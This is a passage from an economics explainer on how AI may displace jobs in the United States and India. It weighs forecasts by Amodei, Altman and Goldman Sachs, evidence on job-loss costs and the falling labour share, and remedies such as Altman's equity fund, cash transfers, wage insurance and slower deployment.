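Americans are also applying to start far more businesses than before the pandemic, which is consistent with Altman's forecast of a boom in small firms, but applications were already high before most companies had tried AI. Early research suggests that start-ups built around AI have smaller and more senior staffs than other start-ups. If so, they are creating few of the junior jobs that larger companies have stopped offering.

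### India's technology workers

Altman made his promise in India, whose best-known office industry sells the kind of work AI does well. Indian IT-services companies write and maintain software for foreign clients, and call centres and back offices answer customers' questions, process insurance claims and collect unpaid bills. Goldman ranked telephone operators, insurance claims clerks and bill collectors among the American occupations most at risk of being replaced by AI.

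Work that a company can send abroad tends to be work that AI can learn, because the client has already written instructions for it, workers receive and return it by computer, and someone measures the results. An American bank that gives this work to AI may not need to dismiss anyone, because it can let a contract with an Indian supplier expire. American data do not count the jobs lost in Bengaluru, so the studies of the United States may miss some of AI's effect.

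The suppliers' business model adds to the risk. Under many contracts, they have billed clients for the hours staff work, so if AI halves the hours, it also halves revenue unless clients order more. The companies have also relied on hiring large numbers of graduates and training them on simple tasks. They can stop this hiring without laying anyone off, and Vembu's account of the industry in August suggests that they have largely stopped.

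Headcounts before the summit were mixed. NASSCOM, the industry's trade body, put the technology workforce at about 5.8 million in the year to March 2025, an increase of 126,000. In July 2025 TCS announced that it would cut about 2 per cent of its staff, or 12,000 people, mostly in middle and senior positions. Its headcount fell from 613,069 at the end of June to 593,314 at the end of September. The chief executive, K. Krithivasan, denied that productivity gains from AI were the reason and blamed a mismatch of skills. His denial is the reverse of AI washing, and TCS has its own reasons to deny a link to AI, since it sells AI services and employs more than half a million people.

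India's official labour force survey is unlikely to settle whether AI has reduced technology jobs. It showed unemployment of around 5 per cent in the second half of 2025, but it covers the whole workforce, and the technology industry employs only about one Indian worker in a hundred. If the industry lost a tenth of its jobs, the national rate would rise by about 0.1 percentage points even if nobody who lost a job found other work. Many would find other work, because few Indians can afford to stay unemployed for long, and the survey counts a former programmer who drives a taxi as employed. Company headcounts and graduate recruitment are therefore better early signs in India than the unemployment rate.

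### What the data would show by 2028

Goldman's economists expect little change in 2027 and more displacement after that. They reason that companies have tended to put off automating until downturns. The share of Americans in routine jobs, such as clerks and machine operators, fell in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not recover afterwards.

They also estimate that up to 9 per cent of workers could lose their current jobs over the whole transition. 赵 explains the arithmetic in *5年消失25%岗位，照片冲洗员、文员等面临淘汰！*, a Chinese account of their October note. In the past, each 1 per cent gain in productivity from new technology has displaced up to 0.6 per cent of workers, and the bank expects AI eventually to add 15 per cent to productivity. Each 1 per cent gain has also raised unemployment by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points, an effect that faded after about two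 years. Unemployment would rise by around five points if the full gain from AI came at once, but would be about one point higher at any time if the gain were spread evenly over ten years. A one-point rise is hard to tell apart from the normal ups and downs of the economy.

The labour economist Guy Berger also expects no lasting mass unemployment, but he foresees much painful change in particular jobs. His *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (2026) describes a long series of transitions at different times, some of them very fast. National averages could then show little disruption in 2028 even if several occupations had collapsed.

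| Forecast | What American data should show by the end of 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Unemployment between 7 and 8 per cent, if it rises steadily towards 10 per cent in May 2030, and far fewer entry-level office jobs | Unemployment near 4 per cent and a recovery in junior office hiring |
| Altman | Clear losses in exposed occupations, and new kinds of work that employ many of the people who left them | Losses without new work, or no visible losses at all |
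| Goldman Sachs | Rising layoffs in exposed occupations from 2028, and much sooner in a recession | A recession in which exposed occupations do no worse than others |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Wide use of AI but gradual changes in the mix of jobs, with more people checking and supervising | Large, rapid cuts at established and heavily regulated companies |

Amodei never said that unemployment would rise steadily, so a low rate in 2028 would make his forecast less likely to come true but wouldn't disprove it. Altman's forecast is the hardest to disprove because it contains no numbers.

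The rate at which people leave or lose their jobs may be the most useful thing to watch. Goldman's economists studied 25 occupations that earlier technologies hit hardest, including typists, travel agents and photo processors. Employment in them fell by about 25 per cent on average over five years, mostly because more people left or lost their jobs and partly because hiring fell. In the ADP data so far, the decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations comes entirely from lower hiring. Either AI's effect is at an early stage or something else is holding back hiring. If experienced workers in exposed occupations start losing their jobs faster than other people do, the first explanation will look much more likely.

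## Who bears the losses and who gets the gains

AI can make a country richer without helping the people whose work it takes over. This objection lay beneath much of the anger at Altman, and it holds even if growth is fast and jobs are plentiful. Imagine an economy of nine workers and one owner, in which AI raises total income by a fifth and everybody still has a job:

| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
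| Five workers whom AI replaces, and who find other jobs | $40,000 each | $28,000 each |
| Four workers whom AI helps | $40,000 each | $44,000 each |
| The owner | $140,000 | $284,000 |
| Total income | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Workers' share of income | 72% | 53% |

Average income rises from $50,000 to $60,000, but five of the nine workers are poorer. Cheaper goods could make up for this, as Altman expects, though prices would have to fall by 30 per cent for $28,000 to buy what $40,000 used to.

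The government could also tax the owner to compensate the workers. The five workers lose $60,000 between them and the owner gains $144,000, so a $60,000 tax paid to the workers would restore their incomes and still leave the owner $84,000 better off. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed counting a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers in this way. The example passes their test even if the owner pays the workers nothing.

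### What losing a job costs

The pay cut in the example is invented, but researchers have found losses nearly as large after mass layoffs. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan followed workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in the 1980s after at least six years with one employer. Six years later, these workers still earned less than similar workers who had kept their jobs, by about 25 per cent of their old pay.

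Steven Davis and Till von Wachter later used American Social Security records to estimate the earnings that men lost over 20 years when they lost their jobs after at least three years at a larger firm. A man lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of his previous earnings if national unemployment was below 6 per cent when he lost his job, and 2.8 years' worth if it was above 8 per cent. For somebody earning $50,000 a year, those losses would be $70,000 and $140,000.

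These studies concern long-serving workers, who have the most to lose because a new employer may not value what they learned at the old one. Young people can also lose out without being laid off. Philip Oreopoulos, von Wachter and Andrew Heisz found that Canadians who graduated in a typical recession initially earned about 9 per cent less than those who graduated in better times, and took about ten years to catch up. If AI is reducing junior hiring in exposed occupations, as the ADP data suggest, some of today's graduates may face similar losses.

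Automation may also lower the wages of people who keep their jobs. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) cites an estimate by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that one more industrial robot per thousand workers in the United States lowered local wages by 0.42 per cent.

None of this research is about generative AI. Antoine Bertheau and colleagues found that earnings fell about three times as much for workers who lost their jobs in Italy, Spain and Portugal as for those in Denmark and Sweden. Differences in labour markets and public policy probably explain part of this gap, so a country may be able to reduce these losses.

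### The falling share that goes to workers

In the third quarter of 2026, American employees' pay and benefits came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, a proportion economists call the labour share. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), this year is on course to be the first with a share below half since records began in 1929.

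The figure includes wages, salaries, bonuses and what employers pay towards pensions and health insurance. It counts a chief executive's salary in the same way as a cleaner's, and excludes the earnings of self-employed people. The other half of national income includes profit, rent, interest, taxes on production and an allowance for equipment wearing out.

Most of the decline in workers' share of income happened before companies could have replaced anyone with a chatbot. The share fell from 58 per cent in 1980 to 51.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026), while the share going to corporate profits rose from 7.2 to 11.7 per cent. If workers' share had stayed at its 1980 level, the average employed American would have received about $12,000 more a year.

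A separate official measure of the labour share, which covers businesses outside farming and includes an estimate for the self-employed, fell to 52.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since 1947. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I don’t think there’s a floor’*, reports that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, attributes the productivity gains behind the fall to ten years of ordinary automation, cost-cutting and investment. Daco thinks AI has so far only concentrated the gains in fewer firms, though he sees no limit to how far the labour share could fall.

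*The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026), published in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics, also found nothing unusual. The share had fallen 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level, in a pattern much like the one after earlier recessions. The fall took place within industries, rather than through a shift towards industries that employ few people. The economists did not test whether AI played a part, and one would also expect a fall within industries if it had.

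The economist Joel Prakken is more sceptical still. He regards a falling labour share as the surest sign that companies are replacing workers with AI agents. Customs duties, which have risen sharply, count as part of business income although neither workers nor owners receive them. In Haver Analytics' *AI and Labor's Share of Income* (2026), he removes such taxes and finds no decline in the labour share between ChatGPT's release and early 2026.

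All three analyses predate the latest figure. Between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, employees' share of gross domestic income fell by 1.8 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points over the previous 45 years. In an economy of about $33 trillion, 1.8 points is nearly $600 billion a year. Data revisions and higher duties may account for some of the fall, but economists will need to re-examine whether AI contributed.

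Restrepo's model shows that a smaller labour share doesn't have to mean lower pay, and pay can even rise. The average wage equals output per worker multiplied by the labour share, so if output per worker rises from $100,000 to $130,000 while the share falls from 60 to 50 per cent, the average wage rises from $60,000 to $65,000. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that wages have usually risen when the share has fallen. In their model, the falling labour share produced about 16 per cent of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019, because the automation that reduced workers' share raised output by a larger proportion.

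Their result assumes competitive markets. If the share falls because a few dominant companies can charge more or pay less, they expect wages to fall too, and Daco's account of concentration makes that a real possibility. Their estimate is also for average wages, which can rise while a large group of workers does worse. Daco calculated that even average compensation was flat or slightly down after inflation in the second quarter of 2026, while output grew.

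### What an Indian worker can fall back on

The people Altman addressed in New Delhi have less protection than Americans. By most estimates, 80 to 90 percent of Indian workers are informally employed, which means their jobs come without social insurance. If they lose work to AI, they usually have no employer to pay severance and no fund to claim from.

India has an unemployment benefit, which the Employees' State Insurance Corporation introduced in 2018. It has paid half of a worker's average daily earnings for up to 90 days, once in a lifetime. The insurance covers only employees below a wage ceiling, which the government set at 21,000 rupees a month in 2017. Many software workers earn more than that, so the scheme excludes much of the office workforce whose jobs AI threatens first.

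Severance is more useful to them. An employer that makes a worker redundant after at least a year owes 15 days' pay for each year of service, and the labour codes that took effect in November 2025 add another 15 days' pay through a reskilling fund. After five years, workers are entitled to a gratuity, a lump sum about the same size as the severance. A software tester with six years at one company might leave with six or seven months' pay, plus savings in a provident fund. That can support the tester during a job search, but it doesn't make up for years on a lower salary.

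Worker protections have large gaps. The severance rules exclude managers and better-paid supervisors, and TCS's cuts in 2025 fell mostly on middle and senior staff. Workers who resign under pressure get no severance. Graduates whom no company hires get nothing, and Vembu says AI has so far affected Indian IT mainly by slowing hiring.

Such a graduate may end up in informal work, perhaps in grocery delivery, which Vembu cited as proof that technology creates jobs. The new codes require delivery platforms to contribute 1 to 2 per cent of their turnover to a welfare fund for these workers. The fund may help with accidents or illness, but it won't replace a programmer's salary.

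Taxing AI's profits might not help these workers either. If an American bank replaces an Indian supplier with AI from OpenAI, the bank gets the savings and OpenAI gets the revenue. The United States can tax both, while India loses the jobs and the supplier's taxes. Even when OpenAI sells to Indian customers, tax treaties generally let India tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company earns them through a fixed base in India. India abolished its special levies on foreign digital companies in 2024 and 2025. It still collects sales tax on foreign subscriptions, but Indian customers bear most of it.

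India can tax its own companies' profits from AI, including those from Tata's data centres, but it can't count on a share of the AI profits made in California. At a 2022 seminar, transcribed in GovAI's *Sam Altman and Bill Gale on Taxation Solutions for Advanced AI*, Altman said the world would eventually need "a very global solution" to this problem. He guessed that low-wage countries might gain most from AI, but said he "could be totally wrong". William Gale, a tax economist at the Brookings Institution, expected resources to flow towards the countries ahead in AI, and the gap between countries to widen, until there was such a solution.

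### Altman's tax on companies and land

The seminar was about Altman's most detailed proposal for sharing the gains, from his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*. (Moore's law is the observation that computing power doubles about every two years.) Altman expected AI to push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and wanted to move taxes from labour to capital. Each year, large American companies would give an American Equity Fund shares worth 2.5 per cent of their market value, and landowners would pay it 2.5 per cent of their land's value in cash. The fund would distribute the shares and cash among all adult citizens.

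Altman estimated that within ten years this could provide about $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults, or nearly $3.4 trillion in total. He assumed that American companies would double in value to about $100 trillion, which would provide $10,000 of the $13,500. Land would provide the rest. If company values then fell by half, the $10,000 would drop to $5,000, perhaps in the same recession that put people out of work.

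Altman preferred shares to cash because he thought people who owned part of a company would welcome its success. Gale said the choice would make little difference at first, but that people might be more likely to save shares than cash, and so build up wealth over 10 or 20 years. The tax would dilute existing owners slowly. If a shareholder sold nothing, their stake in a company would be about 22 per cent smaller after ten years.

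Gale liked the idea of making everyone an owner but worried that if the government taxed companies and land, people could avoid the tax by moving their money into bank accounts, gold, art and yachts. Altman replied that a listed company has a share price, which makes the tax easy to assess, and that a yacht doesn't grow in value as a company does. He was less sure how to stop companies from moving abroad, but suggested taxing them according to their American revenue. Gale thought such international problems were solvable.

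The economist Daniel Susskind argued that a basic income of any size might weaken the solidarity people feel, which comes partly from everyone contributing through work and taxes. Altman agreed that a basic income was "only half the solution". He hoped people would find meaning in making things for one another, a hope he also expressed in New Delhi.

A flat payment also does little to match what each person loses. A translator who loses a $60,000 salary would get the same $13,500 as a shareholder in the company that replaced her. Altman told the seminar that his economic and policy predictions were "probably bad" and that he was "well out of" his depth. Even so, proposing the payment would have answered his critics in New Delhi better than his appeal to history did.

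### The trial of $1,000 a month

Altman also gave about $14 million towards a test of what people do with such money. OpenResearch, a non-profit he chaired, ran the test, one of the largest American trials of unconditional cash. The researchers, led by Elizabeth Rhodes and Eva Vivalt, recruited 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. They chose 1,000 at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years from late 2020, and paid the other 2,000 $50 a month for comparison.

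The people who got $1,000 spent about $310 a month more than the comparison group, mainly on food, rent and transport, and gave more help to others. They reported less stress and better mental health in the first year, but these benefits had faded by the second. The researchers found no clear improvement in physical health or in the quality of people's jobs.

Recipients were 2 percentage points less likely to be working than the comparison group and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. Their incomes, excluding the payments, were about $1,500 a year lower. Critics of basic income saw this as proof that free money discourages work. But recipients got $11,400 a year more in payments than the comparison group, so they were still almost $10,000 a year better off. Some used the money to have more free time, which costs taxpayers money but isn't obviously a bad result if AI reduces the need for labour.

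The trial shows that cash mostly raises poor people's spending and modestly reduces their work. It can't show what would happen if everyone received the money, because 1,000 people are too few to affect rents or wages, and nobody had to pay higher taxes to fund it. The recipients also hadn't lost careers to automation.

In 2024 Altman suggested instead giving everyone a share of AI computing capacity to use, sell or donate. People would then own part of the technology that outperforms them at work, but their income would depend on the price of compute, which he expects to keep falling.

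### OpenAI's proposals and money in 2026

A month after Altman said in Washington that nobody knew what to do, OpenAI published a 13-page paper of suggestions. It proposed robot taxes, a public wealth fund, a four-day week and safety nets that would expand automatically when needed (The Next Web, *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund*, 2026). The wealth fund resembles the one Altman proposed in 2021. AI companies would provide part of its initial money, and it would invest across the AI economy and pay the returns to American citizens, Fortune (2026) reported.

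The paper drew criticism from opposite sides. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, welcomed its proposed help for new businesses but thought the higher taxes it proposed on corporate income and the largest capital gains would stifle innovation. The magazine also complained that OpenAI hadn't specified where the fund's money would come from. This is a serious gap, because a fund earning 4 per cent a year after inflation would need about $6.5 trillion to pay 260 million adults $1,000 each a year.

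Other critics called the ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism", according to *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026). A company gives up little by suggesting taxes that Congress may never pass, and OpenAI had lobbied against rules that would have bound it sooner. In OpenAI's defence, few companies propose higher taxes on their own kind of income, as it did. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) calls the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". The company offered research grants of up to $100,000, which do not support people who have lost their jobs. In August it chose 14 independent projects, as it announced in *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

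The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, has promised larger sums. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, the board's chair, Bret Taylor (2026), promised at least $1 billion over a year for four areas: life sciences, jobs and the economy, resilience to AI's dangers, and community programmes. He gave no separate figure for jobs, although Beaty's headline, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (2026), gives the impression that all the money was for the effects on employment.

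In May, the Foundation committed an initial $250 million to research on the labour market, help for workers and communities, and new ways to distribute AI's gains, Reuters reported. That is about $1,760 for each planned job cut that American employers blamed on AI in the first 11 months of 2026. After OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation's stake in the company was worth about $130 billion, over 500 times the sum it committed.

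The money could still do good if it funded trials that showed governments what works. But a charity can choose whom to help and when to stop, so a worker can't rely on it as she could on a legal right to insurance.

### Retraining, wage insurance and slower deployment

Politicians in many countries, including Modi, offer retraining as the main answer. The Foundation says the evidence for it is mixed, according to Crypto News Australia's *OpenAI Foundation Launches US$250M Effort to Prepare Workers for AI Disruption*. The American programmes with the best results select suitable applicants and train them for an industry with vacancies. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed randomised trials of four such programmes and found that the programmes raised earnings by 14 to 39 per cent in the year after training. General courses for people who have lost their jobs have often raised earnings much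 less. AI makes retraining riskier, because a two-year course is a poor investment if AI can do the new job a year after the course ends.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job, and it doesn't require anyone to guess which jobs will last. One American scheme, for people aged 50 or over who had lost work to foreign trade, paid half the difference for up to two years, to a maximum of $10,000. A worker whose pay fell from $40,000 to $28,000 would have received the full $10,000, less than half of what she lost over those two years. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive found that eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. They estimate that the scheme roughly paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits. The wider programme that included the scheme stopped accepting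 new applicants in 2022.

Such insurance fits the five workers in the example well, because it pays the people who lost according to how much they lost. It does nothing for those who find no job, or for graduates who never had one. Gale favoured a basic income, which would reach people without work, combined with a permanent subsidy for low wages.

Slower deployment would reduce the losses themselves. Gale gave the example of driverless cars, which would cause severe disruption if they replaced every driver overnight. Over many years, most drivers would retire or change jobs anyway. Nobody has tested a deliberate delay of AI, so the evidence is indirect. Davis and von Wachter's results suggest that a job loss costs a worker about twice as much when unemployment is high, which is a reason to avoid many layoffs at once. The slow automation of telephone exchanges also gave the next generation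 time to prepare.

A delay is also the only one of these remedies that would protect a programmer in Bengaluru without requiring government money or an American fund that pays foreigners. But it would work only if rival companies and countries slowed down too. It would also postpone the benefits, and an Indian village without a doctor may lose more from waiting for cheap medical advice than a city with many doctors.
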